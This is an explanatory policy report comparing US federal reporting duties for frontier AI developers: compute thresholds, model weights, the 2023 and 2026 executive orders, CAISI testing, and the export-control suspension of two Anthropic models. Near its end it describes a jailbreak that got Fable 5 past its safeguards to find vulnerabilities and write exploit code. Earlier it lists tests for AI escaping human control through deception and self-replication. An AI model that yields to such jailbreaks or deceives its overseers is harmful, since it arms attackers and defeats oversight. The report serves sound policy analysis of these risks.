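# Mandatory reporting by frontier AI developers: bills in the US Congress compared with executive-branch regimes

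## Frontier models, model weights and kinds of legal duty

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to; the best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Frontier developers test their models for dangerous abilities, keep records of how they trained them and guard the files that contain them. Outsiders see only part of this work. Since 2023 the executive branch has sought more information about it without a new statute. It first used compulsion under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry for national defense, and later turned to voluntary agreements. Members of Congress have meanwhile introduced bills that would make reporting a legal duty.

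These schemes use similar names for quite different things. A "report" can be a public web page or a confidential file for one agency, and a clause about model weights can concern a few pages on building security or a copy of the model itself. Comparing the schemes requires some arithmetic, technical terms and constitutional law.

### Training compute

Sponsors of most of the bills define a frontier model by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that the developer used to train it. The count is easier to estimate than it sounds. A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training the developer's computers run text through the model in small pieces called tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compare the model's guess at the next token with the real one, and adjust the parameters so that the guess improves slightly.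 Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward from the error to the adjustments takes about twice as many. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on methods for studying how models improve with scale, adds the two and arrives at the usual factor of six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 17 trillion tokens of text (1.7 × 10^13) therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 1.02 × 10^26. That is just above 10^26, the threshold for mandatory reporting that the Biden administration set in *Executive Order 14110* (2023) and that most of the bills have kept.

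Operations can also be counted from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the job reached. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses this method with a top speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second and, for some stages of training, a share of 30 percent. At those rates, 10^26 operations would keep 50,000 chips busy for about five weeks, which few companies can afford. The threshold is a total, so a slow cluster that runs for long enough also reaches it. A common mistake in policy papers, including *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is to give the threshold's unit as operations per second.

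Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens gives a theoretical operation count, and the real count varies with the software. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) traces this formula to work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. *ÜberWeb* (2026) gives the example of Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting every parameter would give about 4 × 10^25, some thirty times too many.

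A developer can calculate its total compute from its own records, but outsiders often cannot. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, found that developers of several models had published too little for a direct estimate, so its staff inferred the compute from the models' performance. A government therefore depends largely on developers to tell it who has crossed the compute threshold.

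The threshold of 10^26 operations also catches more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put two public models above it in April 2025 and projected between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. If the law instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, the median would stay at 14 to 16. Whichever threshold a legislator chooses, compute works best as a first filter, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), because better data and algorithms also make models more capable.

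### Model weights

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called weights. The Biden administration defined a model weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs", and for the purposes of these laws, weights and parameters are the same thing. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run or alter the model.

A trillion weights at two bytes each fill about 2 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive and takes about four and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. All parameters count toward the file size, active or not, so a mixture-of-experts model can take little compute to train for its size and still make a large file. Much of the worry about theft arises because training takes five weeks on 50,000 chips, while copying the result takes an afternoon. A thief gets the trained model without paying for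 the training. The thief can also run it on machines where the developer cannot detect misuse or close an account, and can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

Deliberate release has the same technical effect. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies if a danger is discovered later. For this reason, NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended in July 2024 that the government set criteria for which models developers should test before the weights become widely available.

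Protecting model weights takes effort that companies could spend elsewhere. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next advanced model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. The company did this partly to protect the weights better and partly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). The report adds that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ruled out a security incident as the cause. Lawmakers have also concluded that weights need protection. CSIS compared nine state, foreign and industry frameworks for frontier AI and found security measures in all but one, a model framework that Anthropic had proposed earlier. CSIS called the omission surprising.

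### Safety tests and red-teaming

A safety test checks whether a model can do serious harm or help someone do it, and how well its safeguards hold. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to make the model behave dangerously. The subjects listed in the 2023 order are fairly typical: whether the model makes biological weapons easier to obtain, whether it can find and exploit software flaws, whether it can influence real or virtual events through the tools it controls, and whether it could copy itself.

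Suppose testers want to know if a model can break into computers. They set up fifty practice machines with known flaws, give the model a command line and a time limit, and count the machines it gets into. They run the test once with the safeguards customers will have and once with the safeguards off. The model might get into 3 machines in the first run and 31 in the second. The test also produces thousands of pages of logs and a description of the set-up, and the company writes a memo judging how dangerous the model is and saying how the company will respond.

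This matters when a law requires "test results". A company that published only the score of 3 would be reporting accurately, but an official who wanted to know what a thief could do with the weights would need the score of 31. The official would also need to know how the test was set up, since a longer time limit or better tools might have raised both scores.

### Five degrees of disclosure

A developer can open itself to inspection by degrees, from a short statement to a full copy of the model:

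1. The company states who owns and holds the weights and describes how it guards them, with its locks, staff access rules and network defenses. The statement contains none of the weights.
2. The company summarizes its test results. In the example above that might come to one sentence about the score with the safeguards on.
3. The company hands over the full results, including both scores, the logs and the set-up, so that an expert can check its judgment.
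4. The company lets government or other outside testers use the model under supervision and run trials of their own. The weights stay on machines that the company controls.
5. The company delivers the weights. The recipient can then run, test or alter the model alone, and must guard its copy as carefully as the company guards the original.

In summaries of these proposals, "reporting model weight details" usually means reporting information about the weights and hardly ever means handing them over. In the 2023 order, the Biden administration asked companies about "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected them. It covered red-team results in a separate clause and did not ask for the weights themselves. A company could have met the clause on weights with a short document, whereas delivering the weights would have meant transferring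 a 2-terabyte file that a foreign intelligence service would want.

Some developers already give the government supervised access to their models by agreement. According to CSIS, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites companies to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Amodei has proposed going further by giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee.

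Extensive confidential disclosure to the government could tell the public less than a short published summary. The earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave federal testers access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they made no provision for public transparency about the testing.

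### Statutes, orders, regulations and agreements

A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the President signs, or that Congress passes over a veto by a two-thirds vote in each house. It binds everyone it covers, including private companies. It lasts until Congress repeals it, a court strikes it down, or it reaches an end date set in the statute itself, known as a sunset clause.

An executive order is an instruction from the President that binds federal agencies. It can impose duties on private companies only through a power that the Constitution or an existing statute already gives the executive. The Biden administration's 2023 order therefore relied on the Defense Production Act and directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from the companies. Presidents can issue and revoke orders quickly, and Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned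 to office.

An agency regulation is a rule that a department or commission writes under authority from Congress, usually after publishing a draft and taking public comments. It has the force of law for the companies it covers, and the agency normally has to repeat that procedure to change it. Agencies can move faster with an interim rule. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to address a loophole through which Chinese AI developers rented restricted computing power in overseas data centers.

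A voluntary agreement binds only those who sign it, and often only because breaking it would embarrass them. The current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 3 December 2026, administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for it. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Amodei welcomed the accord but has argued that a single company's retreat from its pledges would be enough to put the public at risk.

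Companies that sign such agreements also know that the government has other powers it can use against them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models by using export controls, a power Congress granted for other purposes. It lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal talks. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary rule.

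### Federal law as of 4 December 2026

No federal statute yet imposes a general duty on frontier developers to report their safety tests, although particular companies can face demands under older laws, as Anthropic did in June.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list that the law firm last updated on 3 August, is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with sexual images published without the subject's consent. In late November, Tam's *United States*, a survey of frontier safety rules for businesses, described the bipartisan proposals for audits, incident reports and pre-release tests as not yet law. On 1 December, the FRONTIER Act,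 a House bill that would require incident reports and independent audits, was still under revision. The annual defense bill was also pending, and lawmakers from both parties were trying to attach limits on chip exports to it.

Trump did sign one AI-related statute that week, on 3 December. It speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects and requires new data centers to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) mentions no provisions on safety tests or model weights.

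Some states have enacted their own requirements. California has required large developers since January 2026 to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. A frontier developer in December 2026 can therefore owe a safety report to a state government but no comparable routine report to the federal government.

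## Compelled reports under the 2023 executive order

For most of 2024, the federal government compelled frontier developers to submit reports under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. President Trump rescinded the order before the rule took effect.

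### The text of section 4.2

The reporting duty is in section 4.2 of the order. The Biden administration gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports, "on an ongoing basis", from any company that was developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. The order defined such a model as one that:

- learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels);
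- had at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses;
- performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or would do so after easy modification.

The dangerous tasks included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and escaping human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards before release.

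Companies had to report on three subjects. One was training, which covered any ongoing or planned work on such a model and the physical and digital protections against sophisticated attackers tampering with it. Because companies had to report planned work, the government could learn of a model before it existed.

Developers also had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them and how they were protected. The owner and possessor can differ, for instance when a developer's weights sit on a cloud company's servers.

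Finally, companies had to report how their models performed in red-team tests and what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that writes technical standards, had 270 days to produce guidance for these tests. Until that guidance was issued, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on the order's four listed dangers, from biological weapons to self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require anyone to run a test, so a company that had never checked whether its model could help make a biological weapon had no result to report on that subject.

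Section 4.2 also did not tie the reports to a model's release, although Shepardson (2024), writing for Reuters, described the order as requiring developers to share test results before releasing a model to the public. The order gave the Commerce Department no power to delay or block a release.

Whether a model fits the definition of "dual-use" is partly a matter of judgment, so Biden's order also set numerical thresholds. It required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until those conditions were set, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because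 a specialized biology model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. Such a model might not meet the definition's "broad data" requirement, but the interim thresholds applied to "any model" above them.

The order separately required reports on large computing clusters, which are groups of linked machines that can work on one job. Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a cluster above a set size had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not anyone had used it to train a frontier model. The interim threshold covered machines in a single data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed takes about 44,000 chips that each perform 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second.

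Running at top speed, a cluster of that size performs 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than 12 days, and 10^23 operations in about 17 minutes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, made the same calculation in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) and suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be a better threshold. A cluster that fast could train a 10^26 model in roughly a quarter of a year. A developer with a cluster half the size of the order's threshold would not have had to report the cluster, though it would still have had to report the training.

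In Section 4.2, Biden also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. He based this part on emergency economic powers rather than the Defense Production Act (DPA), and aimed it at foreign hackers. It did not cover American developers' safety tests.

### The survey of January 2024

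Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, described the coming survey at Stanford University in late January 2024. According to a Stanford Emerging Technology Review article, she said that companies would have to tell the department every time they trained a new large language model and share the safety data for review. That was broader than the order, which covered only models above the thresholds. She did not say what the government might do with the information. The article also reported that companies would disclose who owned their training data, but section 4.2 of the order mentions ownership only in relation to model weights. Raimondo told Reuters that companies would have 30 days to respond and that she would regard any unwillingness to comply as "a red flag".

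The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued the survey on 26 January 2024. BIS regularly surveys defense-related industries under the DPA, usually on topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and research. It sent this one to companies it believed were developing dual-use foundation models or planning to. Their answers were due months before NIST's testing guidance, so any red-team results they reported came from tests they had designed or chosen themselves.

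Judging by a trade association's later complaints, BIS appears to have asked companies about benchmark scores, dangerous capabilities, the conditions for a pause and the role of outside evaluators. In *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) asked BIS to let companies explain several points in their own words. It said that companies often put safeguards in the finished application as well as in the model, and that their safety frameworks were more often concerned with whether the right safeguards were in place than with a "pause" in development or deployment. It also said that outside evaluators gave useful advice but were seldom in a position to decide whether a model was fit to deploy. SIIA warned that the benchmarks in the survey, which are standard tests of general ability, would go out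 of date.

Little is known about what companies reported. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) states that companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. It does not name or count the companies, describe any result, or mention the protection of model weights, which the order also covered.

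It is hard to tell which models the red-team results covered. In September 2024 BIS estimated that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Companies may have reported tests of models below the threshold, or of models they had not yet released. The press release is therefore evidence that companies answered, but readers cannot judge from it how complete or useful the answers were.

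### The proposed rule of September 2024

Biden had ordered continuing reports, which a single survey could not provide. BIS therefore published a proposed regulation in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024 and gave the public a month to comment.

BIS presented the reports as information about the defense industry, which is the subject of its DPA surveys. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would need to build frontier models into their products to stay competitive. Officials therefore needed to know how many companies were developing such models, whether the models were reliable enough for uses where an accident could be fatal, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. They also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons. Whether the DPA authorizes collecting information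 for these purposes is a separate legal question.

The rule would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents, organizations formed under American law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. BIS defined "company" to include nonprofits, universities and research centers. For anyone who passed a threshold, the procedure would have run as follows:

1. On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, the company emails BIS a notice of any training run or cluster above the thresholds. The notice covers activity in the past quarter and plans for the next six months, so a notice due on 15 April includes everything planned up to 15 October.
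2. BIS sends detailed questions, and the company has 30 days to answer them.
3. If the notice or the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit after BIS tells it so. This can happen more than once.
4. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has 7 days, and can ask for more time.
5. A company with no further activity above the thresholds confirms this by email every quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row it can stop until it has something new to report.

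Companies would have provided most of the information at the second step. The questions had to cover the order's three subjects, and BIS added other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security. BIS's explanation listed this broad addition among the order's own requirements, but section 4.2 of the order does not include it. Companies that had completed the January survey would have had to report only changes since then.

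A company that decided in May to start a large training run in November would have had to include the run in its notice of 15 July. If BIS had sent its questions on 1 August, the company would have had to answer by the end of the month, two months before training began. A company that decided in late July to start training immediately, on 50,000 chips for five weeks, would have finished in early September, before its first notice was due on 15 October. Its detailed answers would have been due some time in November. Neither company would have needed permission to train.

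The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) advised clients that if they failed to report, the government might compel them to produce the information and they could face criminal prosecution.

BIS kept Biden's figure of 10^26 operations but altered other parts of the interim thresholds:

| What triggers a report | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations in training | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
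| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | Left for a separate survey |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second, without sparsity |
| Network links in a cluster | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
| Location of a cluster | A single data center | No such condition |

Sparsity lets chips skip some of the zeros in a calculation, and manufacturers often advertise the higher speeds it allows. BIS would have made clusters easier to compare by excluding it. BIS also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, since counting the pair as one would have halved a company's total.

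Biden's order applied its threshold to a model's training, but BIS applied its own to a "training run" and did not make clear whether a company had to add the stages of training together. BIS defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main run. If the main run took 7 × 10^25 operations and the later stages took 5 × 10^25, the model would have passed Biden's threshold, but a company could have argued that no single run passed BIS's. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) called the definition unclear and asked for a list of activities that companies did not have to report.

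### The burden estimate

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It also estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, which is roughly the annual work of two and a half full-time employees. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter.

Trade groups thought this far too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reported in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that it had surveyed its members, and that a company would have to coordinate the people who manage its computing infrastructure, build and test its models, forecast customer demand and give legal advice. SIIA and CCIA made similar complaints.

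The 333 hours that the Chamber took to be the maximum for each company is actually the minimum average, because each company's share of BIS's total is smallest when the number of companies is largest. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours. The complaint that BIS underestimated the work is plausible, since the questions were technical and open-ended, but none of the three groups offered its own estimate. If the true figure for 15 companies were ten times higher, each would still need fewer than two full-time employees. That is little staff time for a company that can afford 50,000 chips, although some of the hours would come from specialists whom it could not easily replace.

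### Other public comments

Trade groups and AI safety organizations disagreed most directly about timing. SIIA and CCIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted them once a year. CCIA also wanted companies to have 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions. The Future of Life Institute accepted quarterly reports but wanted companies to disclose unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovering them, because a model's abilities can change unpredictably between reports.

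The look-ahead period affects how much information the government would have lost under a slower reporting schedule. With a six-month look-ahead, reports every six months would still have covered plans up to the next report, but annual reports would have left plans for half of each year unreported in advance. A company reporting each January could have planned a run in August, completed it in October and first told BIS about it the following January.

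SIIA and Future of Life Institute also disagreed about how much data companies should hand over. SIIA warned that BIS could collect more information than it could easily use, and asked officials to request only what national defense required. Future of Life Institute wanted all the raw data from red-teaming, including anomalous results, along with anonymized profiles of the testers that showed their expertise and any financial ties to the company. It gave the example of 100 biologists testing whether a model helps them obtain a biological weapon. On average, the model might give them 10 percent more help than other methods, but ten of them might get 20 percent more and another ten no extra help. Reporting only the average would omit the 20 percent result, which matters most if a single attack could be catastrophic. Where a company could not share the raw data, the Institute wanted at least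 the range and distribution of results, which would have met much of its concern with far less data.

All three trade groups worried about leaks. BIS had promised to treat the reports as confidential under section 705 of the DPA, which prohibits publication unless the President determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defense. The groups wanted BIS to confirm that it would also exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. SIIA and CCIA objected to sending the reports by email. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment does little good if the sender emails the password separately and an intruder gets into the inbox. The objection is strong because a file on how each leading developer guards its weights would help anyone planning to steal them.

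The trade groups also asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster that had not changed. BIS had promised a simple notification for companies with no updates in its explanation of the rule, but the rule's text did not clearly provide for one. SIIA and CCIA also wanted a consistent way to count training compute, and recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

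In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to any use of computing thresholds. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, had raised a related problem when Raimondo announced the survey, which was that a model can be dangerous without passing a computing threshold.

The advocates of stronger oversight also saw a weakness in relying on a company's own account. Future of Life Institute proposed a confidential channel through which employees could contact BIS if they thought their employer's report was misleading or incomplete. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, by the think tank IAPS, recommended a voluntary reporting channel for staff and third parties. Future of Life Institute also wanted a national registry of large groups of advanced chips, with chipmakers reporting large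 purchases and data centers reporting their hardware. Officials could then have looked for companies that had the means to train a frontier model but had not notified BIS. The registry would have brought many more businesses into a scheme that BIS had designed for at most 15.

The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the proposal and urged Congress to authorize it explicitly.

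### The revocation of January 2025

Congress had not done so when Trump took office. On 20 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14148, whose list of rescissions included Biden's AI order, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Biden's order, Executive Order 14110, had lasted less than 15 months, and just under a year had passed since BIS sent out its survey.

The rescission ended the instruction to collect the reports. It also removed one of the authorities BIS had cited for its proposed rule. BIS had cited the DPA and a 2012 order that delegates powers under it as well. BIS appears never to have formally withdrawn the draft or issued a final rule, so the quarterly reports never became compulsory.

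It is less clear what happened to the survey answers. Neither section 4.2 nor the proposed rule set a deadline for officials to delete what they collected. Rescinding the order did not open the answers to the public, because the confidentiality rule in section 705 is in a statute, which a President cannot repeal by executive order.

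## Voluntary reviews under the executive actions of 2025 and 2026

After President Trump rescinded Biden's order, the government still had testing agreements with two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2026 it reached agreements with three more, and Trump invited developers to submit their most capable models for review before release. In September six companies promised him they would have their safety controls audited. All these arrangements are voluntary.

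Trump left open the possibility of a compulsory standard. In December 2025 he directed the chair of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. According to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*, the commission was to start within 90 days after the Commerce Department published a review of state AI laws. Most of the order was aimed at weakening those laws. It also created a task force to challenge them in court and told the department to deny some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. A federal standard adopted to override state laws could easily require less than they do.

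### CAISI's testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI made their agreements in August 2024, while Biden's order was still in force. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the main terms. CAISI evaluates models before and after public release and does research with the developers. Companies often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what someone could do with stolen weights. Experts from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can take place in classified environments.

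By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that developers had not released. These gave officials more direct evidence than the 2024 survey could, because the survey collected only companies' own test results. Outsiders can conclude little from the number, however, because NIST's announcement does not list the models or the findings, and a model tested both before and after release may count twice. NIST describes the purpose of the agreements as "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that receives a worrying result decides for itself what to fix and whether to delay the launch.

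### The order of 2 June 2026

Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump came close to signing an order on frontier models in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed it after inviting AI executives. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the text he signed on 2 June, as Executive Order 14409, was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May.

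Much of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), concerns the defense of government computers. In Section 3, which covers frontier models, Trump abandoned the compute threshold and told officials to develop classified benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

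Testing for ability avoids a weakness of the 10^26 threshold, which covers more models every year whether or not they are dangerous. But a developer can estimate its compute before training starts, while it has to ask the government to find out whether a model has passed a secret benchmark. The benchmarks also test only for hacking. Trump's order would therefore not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, one of the main concerns behind Biden's order, unless the model was also good at hacking.

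Trump gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public gets the model. Press reports often describe this instead as a 30-day review before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to twenty banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, government access could start on 1 September, two months before the public launch. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave officials the model one day before its partners would still be within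 the wording.

Trump assigned the work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with the Commerce Department consulting through NIST. He did not mention CAISI, although its staff had completed more than 40 evaluations. Officials are to share their benchmark assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and to protect the models with rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The order does not require them to publish results or send them to Congress.

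In section 3(c) Trump stated that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This disclaimer applies only to section 3, and in section 5 Trump preserved all the powers agencies already had under other laws. He also stated that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not rely on section 3(c) in court. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on two frontier models under export-control law.

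### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for general use, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

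According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

The information that led to the suspension came from another company. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which gives the fullest account, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes public reports that a US company had warned senior officials that such a bypass gave access to the model's unrestricted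 hacking abilities.

Anthropic disagreed. Its staff found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model they tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. The government's case is harder to judge. Soon after the suspension, the law and policy journal Just Security noted that officials had published neither the order nor their reasons for it.

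Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a license before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time allowed to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

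Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. It said the government had by then given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The company had received no written reasons and had no chance to contest the evidence before the order took effect. Its formal option was to apply for a license.

#### The legal authority

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a license for certain transactions. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which covers items that might reach the military-intelligence services of listed countries, such as China and Russia. He also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that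 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Neither clearly applied. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but Lutnick restricted access for foreign nationals of every country. It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. A customer abroad who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the weights, and BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown adds that the Remote Access Security Act, pending in Congress, would give BIS power over remote access that Lutnick apparently assumed it already had.

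The government could reply that access gives the technology away gradually through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay answers that the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States already exempts compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. That seems a good answer for foreigners living in the United States, but it is less helpful for users abroad, to whom the exemption does not apply.

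The action drew challenges within two weeks. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, called it a significant new application of export-control powers. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, leaving open whether it had the power to impose them.

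#### How the suspension ended

Access returned in stages after talks between Anthropic and the government. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He also exempted the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

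Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the Secretary suspended the models.

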